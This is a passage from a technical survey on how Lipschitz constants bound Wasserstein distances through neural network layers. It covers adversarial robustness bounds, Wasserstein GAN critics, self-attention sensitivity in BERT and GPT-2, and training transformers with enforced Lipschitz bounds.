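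Other methods prevent collapse without choosing a distance. Postels and colleagues describe networks that must reconstruct the input from their features, and networks that first learn to tell individual images apart. Both methods encourage the features to retain information that isn't needed to predict the labels. They don't guarantee how far apart the features of two inputs will be, so a later layer that relies on distance may still place an unfamiliar input close to a familiar one.

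## How Wasserstein distances between distributions pass through layers

A layer's Lipschitz constant limits how much the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. It also limits how much the layer can increase the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, but this limit does not hold for some other common ways of comparing distributions.

### Couplings, W1 and W2

Suppose distribution P has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and distribution Q has half at 1 and half at 5. We can turn P into Q by moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 4 to 5, so all of it moves by 1. We can also move the mass at 0 to 5 and the mass at 4 to 1, for an average distance of 4. Each plan is a coupling, a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X follows P and Y follows Q.

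W1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings, which is 1 here. W2 squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root afterwards. The general formula is

Wₚ(P, Q) = min over couplings of (average of ‖X − Y‖ᵖ)^(1/p).

Squaring gives long moves more weight, so W2 is never smaller than W1. P and Q have means that are at most W1 apart and root-mean-square lengths that differ by at most W2.

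The pushforward of P through a layer f, written f#P, is the distribution of f(X) when X follows P. Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and Q has half at 1 and half at 5, so the W1 distance between them is 1. If f doubles its input, f#P has half its mass at 0 and half at 8, f#Q has half at 2 and half at 10, and the W1 distance doubles to 2.

### The propagation inequality

The proof that an L-Lipschitz layer multiplies Wasserstein distances by at most L takes three lines. *Multiscaling in Wasserstein Spaces* (2025) gives it in this form:

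1. Take the coupling (X, Y) of P and Q with the lowest cost.
2. The pairs (f(X), f(Y)) are a coupling of f#P and f#Q, so Wₚ(f#P, f#Q)ᵖ ≤ average of ‖f(X) − f(Y)‖ᵖ.
3. Since f is L-Lipschitz, that average is at most Lᵖ times the average of ‖X − Y‖ᵖ, which is Lᵖ · Wₚ(P, Q)ᵖ.

Taking the p-th root gives

Wₚ(f#P, f#Q) ≤ L · Wₚ(P, Q).

Lipschitz constants multiply across layers as they do for single inputs, so five layers with constant 2 can increase a Wasserstein distance by a factor of at most 32, and 1-Lipschitz layers can't increase it.

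If a layer also has a lower factor a, as distance-preserving layers do, it never maps two inputs to the same output, so it has an inverse with Lipschitz constant at most 1/a. Applying the inequality to the inverse gives a lower bound:

a · Wₚ(P, Q) ≤ Wₚ(f#P, f#Q).

A residual block whose residual branch has Lipschitz constant α = 0.5 multiplies the Wasserstein distance between two distributions by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A layer with no positive lower bound on this factor can erase the difference between two distributions. For example, the absolute value maps distributions concentrated at 3 and −3 to the same distribution, concentrated at 3.

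No factor smaller than L works for every pair of distributions. If each distribution has all its mass at one point, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two points, and f multiplies that distance by a factor arbitrarily close to L for some pairs of points. *Random-like properties of chaotic forcing* (2021) notes that the map from P to f#P has the same Lipschitz constant as f.

The bound can be far too large for a particular pair of distributions. The layer diag(2, 0.5) has constant 2, but it halves the distance between two distributions that differ only by a shift in the second coordinate. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, give an example with the sigmoid, whose Lipschitz constant is 0.25, its slope at 0. If all of P's mass is at 5, where the curve is nearly flat, the output distance is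 at most 0.13 times the input distance for any Q. If W2(P, Q) is 10, the global constant allows an output distance of 2.5, although the sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1.

This tightens the bound for non-linear functions by allowing a fixed error in steep regions that contain little mass. In experiments, the tightened bound could be orders of magnitude smaller than the Lipschitz bound, but the two are equal for linear functions.

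A function with no finite Lipschitz constant may have no such bound. *Wasserstein sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation* (2020) illustrates this with the exponential function and bell curves. Shifting a bell curve with standard deviation 1 by 0.1 changes W1 and W2 by 0.1 wherever the curve is centred. After the exponential is applied, the means differ by 0.17 if the original curve was centred at 0 and by about 3,800 if it was centred at 10. W1 is at least as large as the difference in means, which grows without limit as the centre increases, so no single factor works for every centre.

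### What a small average distance leaves open

Suppose 1% of a distribution's mass moves by a distance of 1 and the rest stays where it is. The average distance and the average squared distance are both 0.01, so W1 = 0.01 and W2 = √0.01 = 0.1. Both Wasserstein distances are small, but 1% of the inputs have moved more than twice as far as the largest standard test radius for CIFAR-10 (108/255, or about 0.42).

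A small Wasserstein distance therefore limits how many inputs can move far, but it doesn't guarantee that every input stays close to where it started. The share of the mass that moves farther than r in the optimal coupling is at most (Wₚ/r)ᵖ, since a larger share would by itself make the distance exceed Wₚ. If a classifier has a certified radius of 36/255 on every input, a shift with W1 = 0.01 can move at most about 7% of inputs outside their certified balls, compared with about 0.5% for a shift with W2 = 0.01.

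Adversarial robustness requires a limit on every input, which corresponds to W∞. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines it as

W∞(P, Q) = min over couplings of (the largest ‖X − Y‖, ignoring pairs with probability 0).

In the 1% example, W∞ = 1. An attacker who can change each image by at most ε can only produce distributions within W∞ distance ε of the original. For this reason, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) models attacks with W∞ balls. The propagation inequality holds for W∞ too, because no pair's distance can grow by more than a factor of L.

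Couplings also show when robustness is impossible. If an image of one class lies within 2ε of an image of another, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and any classifier must get one of them wrong. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) turns this into a lower bound for two equally common classes with distributions P and Q. Under attacks of size ε, every classifier has an error rate of at least

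½ · (1 − (Wₚ(P, Q)/(2ε))ᵖ).

If the W1 distance between the classes is 1 and ε is 1, the error rate is at least 25%. The bound gives no information when 2ε is smaller than that distance.

### Why total variation and KL divergence miss small shifts

Total variation is the smallest share of the mass that has to move to turn one distribution into another. It is also a transport cost, but it counts all moved mass equally, however far the mass moves. If 1% of the mass moves to places that were empty, total variation is 0.01 whether it moves by 0.001 or 1,000. If every photograph in a collection gets slightly brighter and none of the new images matches an old one, total variation is 1, its maximum.

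The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities two distributions assign to the same point. It is infinite if the first distribution has mass where the second has none, as with the brightened photographs. For smooth distributions it is finite but depends on how wide they are. Shifting a bell curve by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 if its standard deviation is 1, and 50 if it is 0.01. W1 and W2 are 0.1 in both cases.

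Total variation and KL divergence cannot measure how much a layer amplifies a shift. An invertible layer leaves both unchanged even if it multiplies every distance by 1,000, because it moves each point without changing its probability.

A small total variation limits W1 if the inputs are bounded, because no mass can move farther than the largest distance between two inputs. For CIFAR-10 images with values between 0 and 1, that distance is √3,072, or about 55, so W1 is at most about 55 times the total variation. The total variation can still be large when W1 is small.

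### Approximation error and random layers

Wasserstein distances can also compare two different networks on the same inputs. Pairing f(X) with g(X) gives a coupling of the two output distributions, so

Wₚ(f#P, g#P) ≤ (average of ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ᵖ)^(1/p).

If a compressed copy of a network always gives outputs within 0.02 of the original's, the output distributions are at most 0.02 apart.

When every layer is an approximation, each layer's error passes through the layers after it. Suppose each of five layers adds an error of 0.01. If the layers are 1-Lipschitz, the total error is at most 0.05. If their Lipschitz constant is 2, the first error can grow by a factor of 16, and the total can reach 0.01 · (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 0.31. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (Lee, Ge and colleagues, 2017) assumes 1-Lipschitz functions for this reason. It shows that a deep network can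 approximate a chain of sufficiently smooth functions, with a bound on the W2 error that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the chain.

Some networks have random weights. Dropout switches off random neurons, and Bayesian networks keep a probability distribution over each weight. Even a single input then produces a distribution of outputs. To bound how such a layer changes W2, apply the same random draw of the weights to both members of each pair. If the layer's Lipschitz constant is L for a given draw,

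W2 after the layer ≤ √(average of L²) · W2 before the layer.

A layer that multiplies its input by 0.5 or 3 with equal probability increases W2 by a factor of at most 2.15 and W1 by a factor of at most 1.75, the average of the two multipliers.

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, use this inequality to approximate the output distribution of a trained network with random weights. Their approximation is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and it comes with a proven limit on its W2 distance from the true output distribution. For Gaussian weights, the method works as follows:

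1. The first layer multiplies a fixed input by Gaussian weights, so its output is exactly Gaussian.
2. A compression step merges similar components if the mixture has too many. This happens only from the second layer on.
3. A discretisation step replaces each Gaussian with a grid of points, each of which takes the mass closest to it.
4. The activation function acts on each point exactly.
5. The next layer's random weights turn each point into a new Gaussian, and the process returns to step 2.

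The third step has a W2 error that they can calculate exactly for a single Gaussian. Replacing a bell curve of standard deviation 1 with its centre gives an error of 1, and replacing it with two points at −0.80 and 0.80 gives 0.60. At each layer the bound is updated by

new bound = L · (old bound + compression error + discretisation error),

where L is the activation's Lipschitz constant times √(average of the squared constant of the random linear part).

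In one example with two hidden layers, the values of L are 0.5 and 0.41. An error from the first discretisation passes through both, so about a fifth of it reaches the output. To keep the final error below 0.2, the first layer can have an error of up to 0.49. With five well-placed points, the first layer's error is 0.23, and the whole approximation has a proven error of 0.12.

The proven bounds were much looser for larger networks. The table shows W2 errors divided by the root-mean-square length of the approximate output, using ten grid points per Gaussian. Adams and colleagues estimated the measured errors by comparing 1,000 samples from each distribution.

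| Task | Random part of the network | Measured error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine curves | 1 hidden layer, Bayesian | 0.0011 | 0.33 |
| Noisy sine curves | 2 hidden layers, Bayesian | 0.0036 | 1.64 |
| MNIST | 1 hidden layer, Bayesian | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 2 hidden layers, Bayesian | 0.0013 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 hidden layers, Bayesian | 0.049 | 2.36 |
| MNIST | 1 hidden layer, dropout | 0.28 | 0.94 |
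| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network with dropout, plus a Bayesian layer | 0.27 | 180 |

A bound above 1 is nearly useless because it doesn't even rule out a network whose output is always zero. The bounds are loose for the same reason the product bound is, and for the Bayesian layers, the average squared norm of the weights is itself only an upper estimate.

More computation tightens the bounds. Adams and colleagues prove that they can make the error as small as desired, and in their experiments the bound fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of grid points. Dropout networks needed many more mixture components, because switching neurons on and off produces many separate clusters of outputs. Going from 10 to 10,000 components lowered the bound from 0.94 to 0.36 for the MNIST network with dropout, but only from 180 to 145 for the CIFAR-10 network with dropout.

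### Clouds of token vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. A text with m tokens therefore gives m points, which can be treated as a distribution with mass 1/m at each point.

Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, bound the distance between two such clouds. Put the token vectors in the rows of matrices Z and Z′. Then

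W2 ≤ ‖Z − Z′‖/√m,

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The proof pairs each token with its own counterpart, which is one possible coupling, and its average squared distance is ‖Z − Z′‖²/m. If one token in a hundred moves by 1, the bound is 0.1, as in the example with 1% of the mass. The true W2 may be smaller because another pairing may cost less. If two tokens swap vectors, for instance, the cloud is unchanged and W2 is 0.

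Ding and colleagues use these distances to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. They sample ten answers to the same prompt, take each answer's token vectors from the model's middle layer, and average the W2 distances between all pairs of answers. A high average means the answers disagree. If each answer's cloud of vectors moves by at most ε in the sense of the bound above, the average changes by at most 2ε, because each distance is between two clouds and both can move.

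This stability doesn't make the score accurate, since a model that repeats the same false answer ten times gets a low score. On four datasets, the score's average AUROC for telling hallucinated cases from correct ones was between 0.70 and 0.74 for five open models. The best of five earlier methods reached between 0.69 and 0.72. The gain was small but appeared for every model.

### Measuring W1 with a 1-Lipschitz function

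So far the Lipschitz constant has served to bound a Wasserstein distance. Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality works in the other direction and uses 1-Lipschitz functions to measure one:

W1(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of (average of f on P − average of f on Q).

Half of this is easy to prove. For any 1-Lipschitz f and any coupling (X, Y), the difference between the averages of f is the average of f(X) − f(Y), which can't exceed the average of ‖X − Y‖. So every such f gives a lower bound on W1, and every coupling gives an upper bound. By the theorem, the best function and the best coupling give the same number.

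In the example where 1% of the mass moves by 1, the average output of a 1-Lipschitz function can change by at most 0.01, although individual outputs may change by as much as 1. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the average output can change by at most L · W1.

The theorem also determines the slope of the best function. Under the best coupling, f(X) − f(Y) never exceeds ‖X − Y‖ but has the same average, so the two must be equal for almost every pair. The function therefore has slope 1 along the line segment between X and Y. This is why layers that preserve gradient length gave much better estimates of W1 than ReLU layers in the experiments by Anil and colleagues.

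Wasserstein GANs, which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed in 2017, use the duality to generate images. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, so its output distribution is the pushforward of the noise. In the Wasserstein version, the other network, called the critic, has a bounded Lipschitz constant and is trained to maximize its average output on real images minus its average output on generated ones. That difference approximates W1 up to a scale factor, and the generator is trained to reduce it. W1 falls steadily as the distribution of generated images approaches that of real ones, whereas total variation stays at 1 until the two distributions overlap.

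### Why the best critic can be a poor classifier

A critic trained on two classes instead of real and generated images can classify inputs by the sign of its score. Because the critic is 1-Lipschitz, the absolute value of the score is a certified radius. Béthune and colleagues show that maximising the W1 objective produces the classifier with the largest average certified radius. They also prove that this classifier can be barely more accurate than chance.

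Six points on a line show how this happens. The W1 objective is the positive class's average score minus the negative class's average score.

| Position | Class | Score of the line 3.5 − x | Score of a zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | positive | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | negative | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | positive | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | negative | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | negative | −3.5 | −2.5 |

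Both functions are 1-Lipschitz. The zigzag classifies every point correctly, while the line gets the points at 3 and 4 wrong. But the objective is 3 for the line and only 2.33 for the zigzag. The best coupling moves 0 to 3, 2 to 5 and 4 to 7. The best function must have slope −1 on all three of these overlapping intervals, so it must be a straight line. Bending the line to correct the two points would lower the scores of points far from the boundary, and those losses count in full toward the objective.

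With 100 points per class in the same alternating pattern, the straight line can't exceed 51% accuracy at any threshold, although a zigzag would still classify every point correctly.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, found the same weakness on two interlocking crescents of points, where the critic's scores for the two classes overlapped even though the classes themselves were easy to separate. They add a hinge term to the loss:

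−(W1 objective) + λ · average of max(0, m − y · f(x)),

where y is 1 or −1 for the two classes, m is the desired margin and λ is a weight. With m = 0.5, the loss on the six points is −3 + λ/3 for the line and −2.33 for the zigzag, so the zigzag wins once λ exceeds 2. Serrurier and colleagues state that the combined loss gives a perfect classifier for any λ of at least 0 if the classes are far enough apart, but the example shows that λ must also be large enough.

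The combined loss still corresponds to a transport problem, but one that can give extra weight to the closest pairs of points from opposite classes, which are the hardest to classify. A hinge term alone would be zero for every example beyond the margin. If m is so large that no example reaches it, the hinge term becomes the W1 objective and has the same weakness. According to Béthune and colleagues, the same happens to cross-entropy at a very high temperature, which is consistent with the poor results at the highest temperature in the AOL experiments.

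Serrurier and colleagues tested the loss on detecting glasses in photographs of faces. The table shows accuracy on 500 images under two standard attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini-Wagner, with perturbations of Euclidean size 2 and 5.

| Attack | Adversarial training | 1-Lipschitz, cross-entropy | 1-Lipschitz, hinge only | 1-Lipschitz, hinge and W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
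| PGD, size 2 | 82.0% | 84.2% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| PGD, size 5 | 61.4% | 48.0% | 34.9% | 69.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, size 2 | 32.1% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 88.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, size 5 | 13.2% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 56.4% |

The combined loss lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the hinge loss alone, and roughly doubled accuracy under the larger attacks. The changes needed to fool this network were also easier to interpret, since they tended to add something around the eyes of people without glasses and remove the frames from people wearing them.

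These results were measured under attack. The networks' certificates aren't strict, because the convolutional layers used a correction for overlapping windows that Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge isn't a strict upper bound. For several classes, they train one 1-Lipschitz score per class, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2 rather than by √2.

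## Self-attention and its sensitivity in Wasserstein-2 distance

A language model uses self-attention to combine information from different words. A linear layer applies the same matrix to every input, so the matrix's spectral norm bounds its sensitivity. But self-attention is much harder to bound because it computes new mixing weights for every text.

### How attention mixes tokens

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns a text into token vectors x₁, …, xₙ. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them, followed by a linear map. For each pair of tokens it computes the score

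sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √k,

where Q and K are learned matrices and k is the length of the vector Qxᵢ. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output for token i is

V · Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ,

where V is a third learned matrix. The scores depend on Q and K only through the matrix A = KᵀQ/√k. Transformers run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs.

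### Why there is no global Lipschitz constant

Suppose each token is a single number, all three matrices equal 1, and the tokens are 0, 10 and −10. The first token's scores are all 0, so each weight is 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token moves to 0.01, its scores become 0.0001, 0.1 and −0.1, and its output becomes 0.67. The output changes 67 times as much as the token. If the other two tokens are at 100 and −100, the factor for very small changes is 6,667.

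Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this growth has no limit. For one-dimensional tokens with V = 1, a token at 0 has the slope

1/n + A · (variance of the tokens),

and the variance can be as large as we like. No finite Lipschitz constant therefore holds for all inputs, whichever of the usual vector norms measures the distance.

Self-attention's sensitivity comes from its scores, which are products of inputs. Like the function that squares a number, they get steeper as the inputs grow. Softmax isn't the cause, since its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, which *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows is tight across the same family of norms.

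On a bounded set of inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, though it can be enormous. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting to bounded inputs matters little in practice because a model can only receive finitely many inputs.

### Reading a text as a distribution

Swapping two input tokens in self-attention swaps their outputs and changes nothing else. The layer therefore treats the tokens as an unordered collection, so we can again represent a text as a distribution with equal mass at each token. The token vectors themselves must encode word order.

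Attention then maps an input distribution μ to an output distribution. The function g_μ takes a token x to its output when the other tokens follow μ, and the output distribution is the pushforward of μ through g_μ. Changing μ also changes g_μ, whereas an ordinary layer applies the same function to every distribution.

W2 suits this setting because it extends Euclidean distance. For a small enough change, the optimal pairing matches every token with itself, so W2 is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of vectors divided by √n, where n is the number of tokens. The output distance is divided by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio of output distance to input distance. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use this to show that a Lipschitz bound in W2 also bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant for every number of tokens.

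The proof that attention has a W2 bound separates the two effects of replacing μ with ν:

W2(g_μ#μ, g_ν#ν) ≤ W2(g_μ#μ, g_μ#ν) + W2(g_μ#ν, g_ν#ν).

In the first term on the right, the tokens move but the function stays the same. If no token is longer than R, this function has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖V‖‖A‖R², where the bars stand for the spectral norm. In the second term, the tokens stay the same but the function changes. This term is at most

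‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²) · W2(μ, ν).

The exponential is there because scores lie between −‖A‖R² and ‖A‖R², so one token can get up to e^(2‖A‖R²) times the weight of another.

### Two bounds for tokens of limited length

Castin and colleagues give two bounds for tokens of length at most R. The first depends on the number of tokens:

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

The second, which follows from calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, is the W2 bound obtained by adding the two terms and rounding up:

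‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²).

If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, the first bound is √(15n + 3) and the second is 4e², or about 29.6, so the second is smaller once n exceeds 58. The proof in the appendix gives n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which tightens the first bound, so the second is smaller only above about 145 tokens.

The first bound grows as √n because the attention weights of many tokens can be concentrated on the same one. Suppose there are 100 one-dimensional tokens, one at 3 and the other 99 at −3, with V = 1 and A = −1, so that tokens of opposite sign get high scores with each other. For each of the 99, more than 99.999% of the attention weight falls on the token at 3. If that token moves by 0.01, 99 outputs move by about 0.01 each. The Euclidean change in the output is about 0.0995, which is nearly √100 = 10 times the change in the input. In W2, the input distance is 0.001 and the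 output distance is about 0.00995, so the factor is the same.

The second bound doesn't depend on n because a token of bounded length can outweigh only a limited number of others. With R = 1 in the same example, the lone token gets only 7% of each other token's weight, and its share falls as more tokens join the cluster.

But the exponential rises extremely quickly with R. The table uses ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1:

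| Largest token length R | First bound, 100 tokens | W2 bound | Tokens needed for the W2 bound to be smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 29.6 | about 58 |
| 2 | 140 | 39,000 | 7.7 million |
| 3 | 313 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 15.5 | 8,333 | 3 × 10²¹¹ | about 10⁴¹⁷ |

The last row uses the average token norm that Castin and colleagues measured at the input of an attention layer in BERT. At that norm, the W2 bound is useless regardless of the text's length.

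The exponential in the bound reflects the true Lipschitz constant, which also grows exponentially with R² if the number of tokens does so at a suitable rate. This happens for inputs with a single token on one side and all the others on the other, as in the example. For trained BERT and GPT-2 models, Castin and colleagues estimate that the exponent is in the hundreds or more, so real texts are far too short to show this growth. The √n bound is the relevant one for these texts, and it grows at the right rate in the worst case.

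Self-attention is usually less sensitive at very long tokens than Kim and colleagues' example suggests. Castin and colleagues fix an arrangement of tokens and scale it up. For almost every arrangement, each token's attention weight eventually concentrates entirely on a single token, and the local Lipschitz constant approaches a limit of at most ‖V‖√n. The exceptions include arrangements with a token exactly at 0, as in the example with 10 and −10. Near an exception, the local Lipschitz constant can still be very large before it approaches the limit, so this result doesn't give a usable bound for a particular text.

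### What happens in BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant in real attention layers. They used passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, and computed the spectral norm of each layer's Jacobian by power iteration.

In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), so doubling a text's length raised it by about 19%. Growth as √n would have raised it by about 41%. The growth appeared at different depths and with or without masking, which stops each token from using later ones.

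They then built inputs with one token far from a cluster of identical ones, like those in the proof of the lower bound. The constant grew as √n on these inputs. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as long as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, the same growth appeared only when the tokens had length 100, compared with 27.7 for real text. These inputs were lists of vectors fed directly into a layer, and there may be no text that produces them.

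In pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed R. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, so the average size of its tokens depends on the length of the passage, and R changes along with n.

### Masked attention needs a different distance

Models that generate text use masked attention, where each token's output depends only on that token and those before it. This makes the outputs depend on token order, which ordinary W2 does not account for.

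With V = 1 and equal weights, masked attention maps the one-dimensional tokens 0 and 2, in that order, to 0 and their average, 1. If the tokens arrive as 2 and then 0, the outputs are 2 and 1. The two inputs are the same cloud, with W2 distance 0, but the output clouds are at distance 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant can hold.

Castin and colleagues solve this by giving every token a position between 0 and 1 and allowing mass to move only between tokens at the same position. The distance between the two orderings is then 2, and the distance between their outputs is √2. With this change, both kinds of bound hold for masked attention, with n + 1 replacing 4n + 1 in the first.

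The new distance between two inputs is infinite if their distributions of positions differ, as they do for two texts with different numbers of tokens. A bound in this distance can therefore cover replacing a token, but not inserting or deleting one.

### Normalisation and the choice of norm

Transformers normalise their tokens, which limits R by bounding the length of the tokens the attention layer receives. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry.

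LayerNorm, however, also has a large Lipschitz constant. If a token's entries are nearly equal, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies any change. Implementations add a small number ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant by the largest entry of γ divided by √ε. This bound is about 316 when γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting.

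Emadi also shows that the dependence on n comes from the way we measure distance. He divides each token's Euclidean length by the square root of its number of entries, which gives its root-mean-square (RMS) size, and takes the largest value over all tokens. A weighted average of tokens can't be larger than the largest of them, so mixing never increases this norm. In the earlier example, one input token and 99 outputs each move by 0.01, so the largest change is 0.01 both before and after mixing. Converting a bound in this norm to Euclidean distance can reintroduce a factor of √n.

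For tokens with RMS size at most B, his bound on attention is a sum over heads of

‖V‖ + (2dB²/√k) · ‖Q‖‖K‖‖V‖,

times the spectral norm of the matrix that combines the heads. Here d is the number of entries in a token. The first term covers the change in the averaged tokens, and the second covers the change in the weights. With d = 768, twelve heads with k = 64, B = 1 and every spectral norm equal to 1, the bound is 2,316 for a text of any length.

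A full transformer layer also has skip connections, two LayerNorms and an ordinary feed-forward block. If the feed-forward block has Lipschitz constant 1, Emadi's formula for the most common arrangement gives a Lipschitz bound of about 230 million per layer. Multiplying the bounds for twelve layers gives about 10¹⁰⁰. The result is this large mostly because the formula assumes the worst case for LayerNorm in every layer, which real tokens are unlikely to approach.

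The sensitivity of the weights also depends on how they are distributed. Emadi proved that if no score changes by more than a small δ, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most about θδ, with

θ = 4 · p(1 − p),

where p is the share of one group when the weights are split into two groups as evenly as possible. If one token has 90% of the weight, θ is 0.36. With weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, θ has its maximum value of 1, because the weights split into two equal halves. Attention that concentrates on a few tokens can therefore be as sensitive as attention spread over all of them.

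He found this during the early training of three models with 774 million parameters. The average largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every layer he sampled. Only a minority of tokens put so much weight on a single other token that θ fell substantially. In vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) found that a training penalty on the distribution of attention weights significantly lowered the network's local Lipschitz constant. So a training penalty can reduce this sensitivity, but more focused attention alone doesn't seem to do so reliably.

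### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues proposed changing the scores so that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant even when the inputs are unbounded. Their L2 attention replaces the product of Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ with minus the squared distance between them, so distant tokens get very little weight. They also require Q and K to be the same matrix, because L2 attention is not Lipschitz if they differ. With equal matrices, every token is at distance 0 from itself and so gives itself the largest weight.

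This fixes the problem in the first example. With tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the first token now gives each of the others a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and moving it slightly hardly changes its output.

The Lipschitz bound for L2 attention in Euclidean distance still grows with the number of tokens n, as √n · log n. At 1,000 tokens it is about 590, before including the weight matrices and the width of the heads. Dividing the layer's output by the bound would make the layer 1-Lipschitz, but would shrink the output for ordinary texts far more than necessary.

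Castin and colleagues point to the same obstacle for standard attention, where a single divisor that works for every length must be at least as large as the constant for the longest text. They consider dividing by the √n bound more promising if the number of tokens is fixed, as in many vision transformers.

### Training transformers with an enforced bound

LipsFormer (Qi and colleagues, 2023) replaces several parts of a vision transformer with Lipschitz versions. It changes the attention scores and skip connections and removes LayerNorm, but does not constrain the weight matrices during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) add in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that its published code may not have a finite Lipschitz bound, because it sets ε to 0 in a normalisation step inside attention.

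Newhouse and colleagues enforced a bound throughout training. They measured distance by the largest RMS size of any token, as Emadi does, so their results don't directly bound W2. Their design has four main parts:

- They divide the attention scores by k instead of √k, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz with respect to its queries, keys and values if these have RMS size at most 1. They then multiply the output by 1/3, because all three depend on the same input.
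- Each skip connection is a weighted average of the input and the block's output, with weights (N − 1)/N and 1/N in a network with N layers.
- They remove LayerNorm and divide the activation GELU by its steepest slope, about 1.13.
- After every training step, they reduce any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit.

One of their methods for the last step, called spectral soft cap, applies σ − ασ³ to every singular value σ and then applies σ + ασ³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while 0.2 changes by less than 0.00002. The method lowers large singular values and barely changes small ones, while spectral normalisation scales them all down by the same factor. It relies on Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so α can be set just large enough to undo any growth beyond the limit.

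A small three-layer transformer trained with this method, with about two million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2, predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than a larger published baseline's, but Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

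| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The bound rises so fast because larger weights allow larger tokens, which make attention steeper, and these effects multiply from layer to layer.

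The small activations suggest that the true constants are much lower than the bounds, but a bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives no useful robustness guarantee. The constrained models did train stably without LayerNorm, while the same design without weight limits diverged.

Even the bound of 10 is too weak to certify a prediction when a single token changes. Input token vectors have RMS size at most 1, so replacing one token can cause an RMS change of up to 2 in the input and up to 20 in the logits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an RMS change of 20 could in principle raise one logit by almost 4,500.

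*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) also studies what such networks can represent. It constructs transformers that are 1-Lipschitz in each token when the rest of the text is fixed. For a fixed token, the output is Lipschitz in the W1 distance between the surrounding texts, with a constant that depends on input size and network depth. The step size that keeps each attention layer 1-Lipschitz also depends on input size, so the construction still needs bounded tokens.

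### Attention as a Wasserstein flow

If each layer moves the tokens only a little, we can treat depth as time and the tokens as a fluid. The system is a Wasserstein gradient flow if the distribution of tokens always moves in the direction that changes some energy fastest, with a Wasserstein distance measuring how far it moves. This is the counterpart of gradient descent for distributions.

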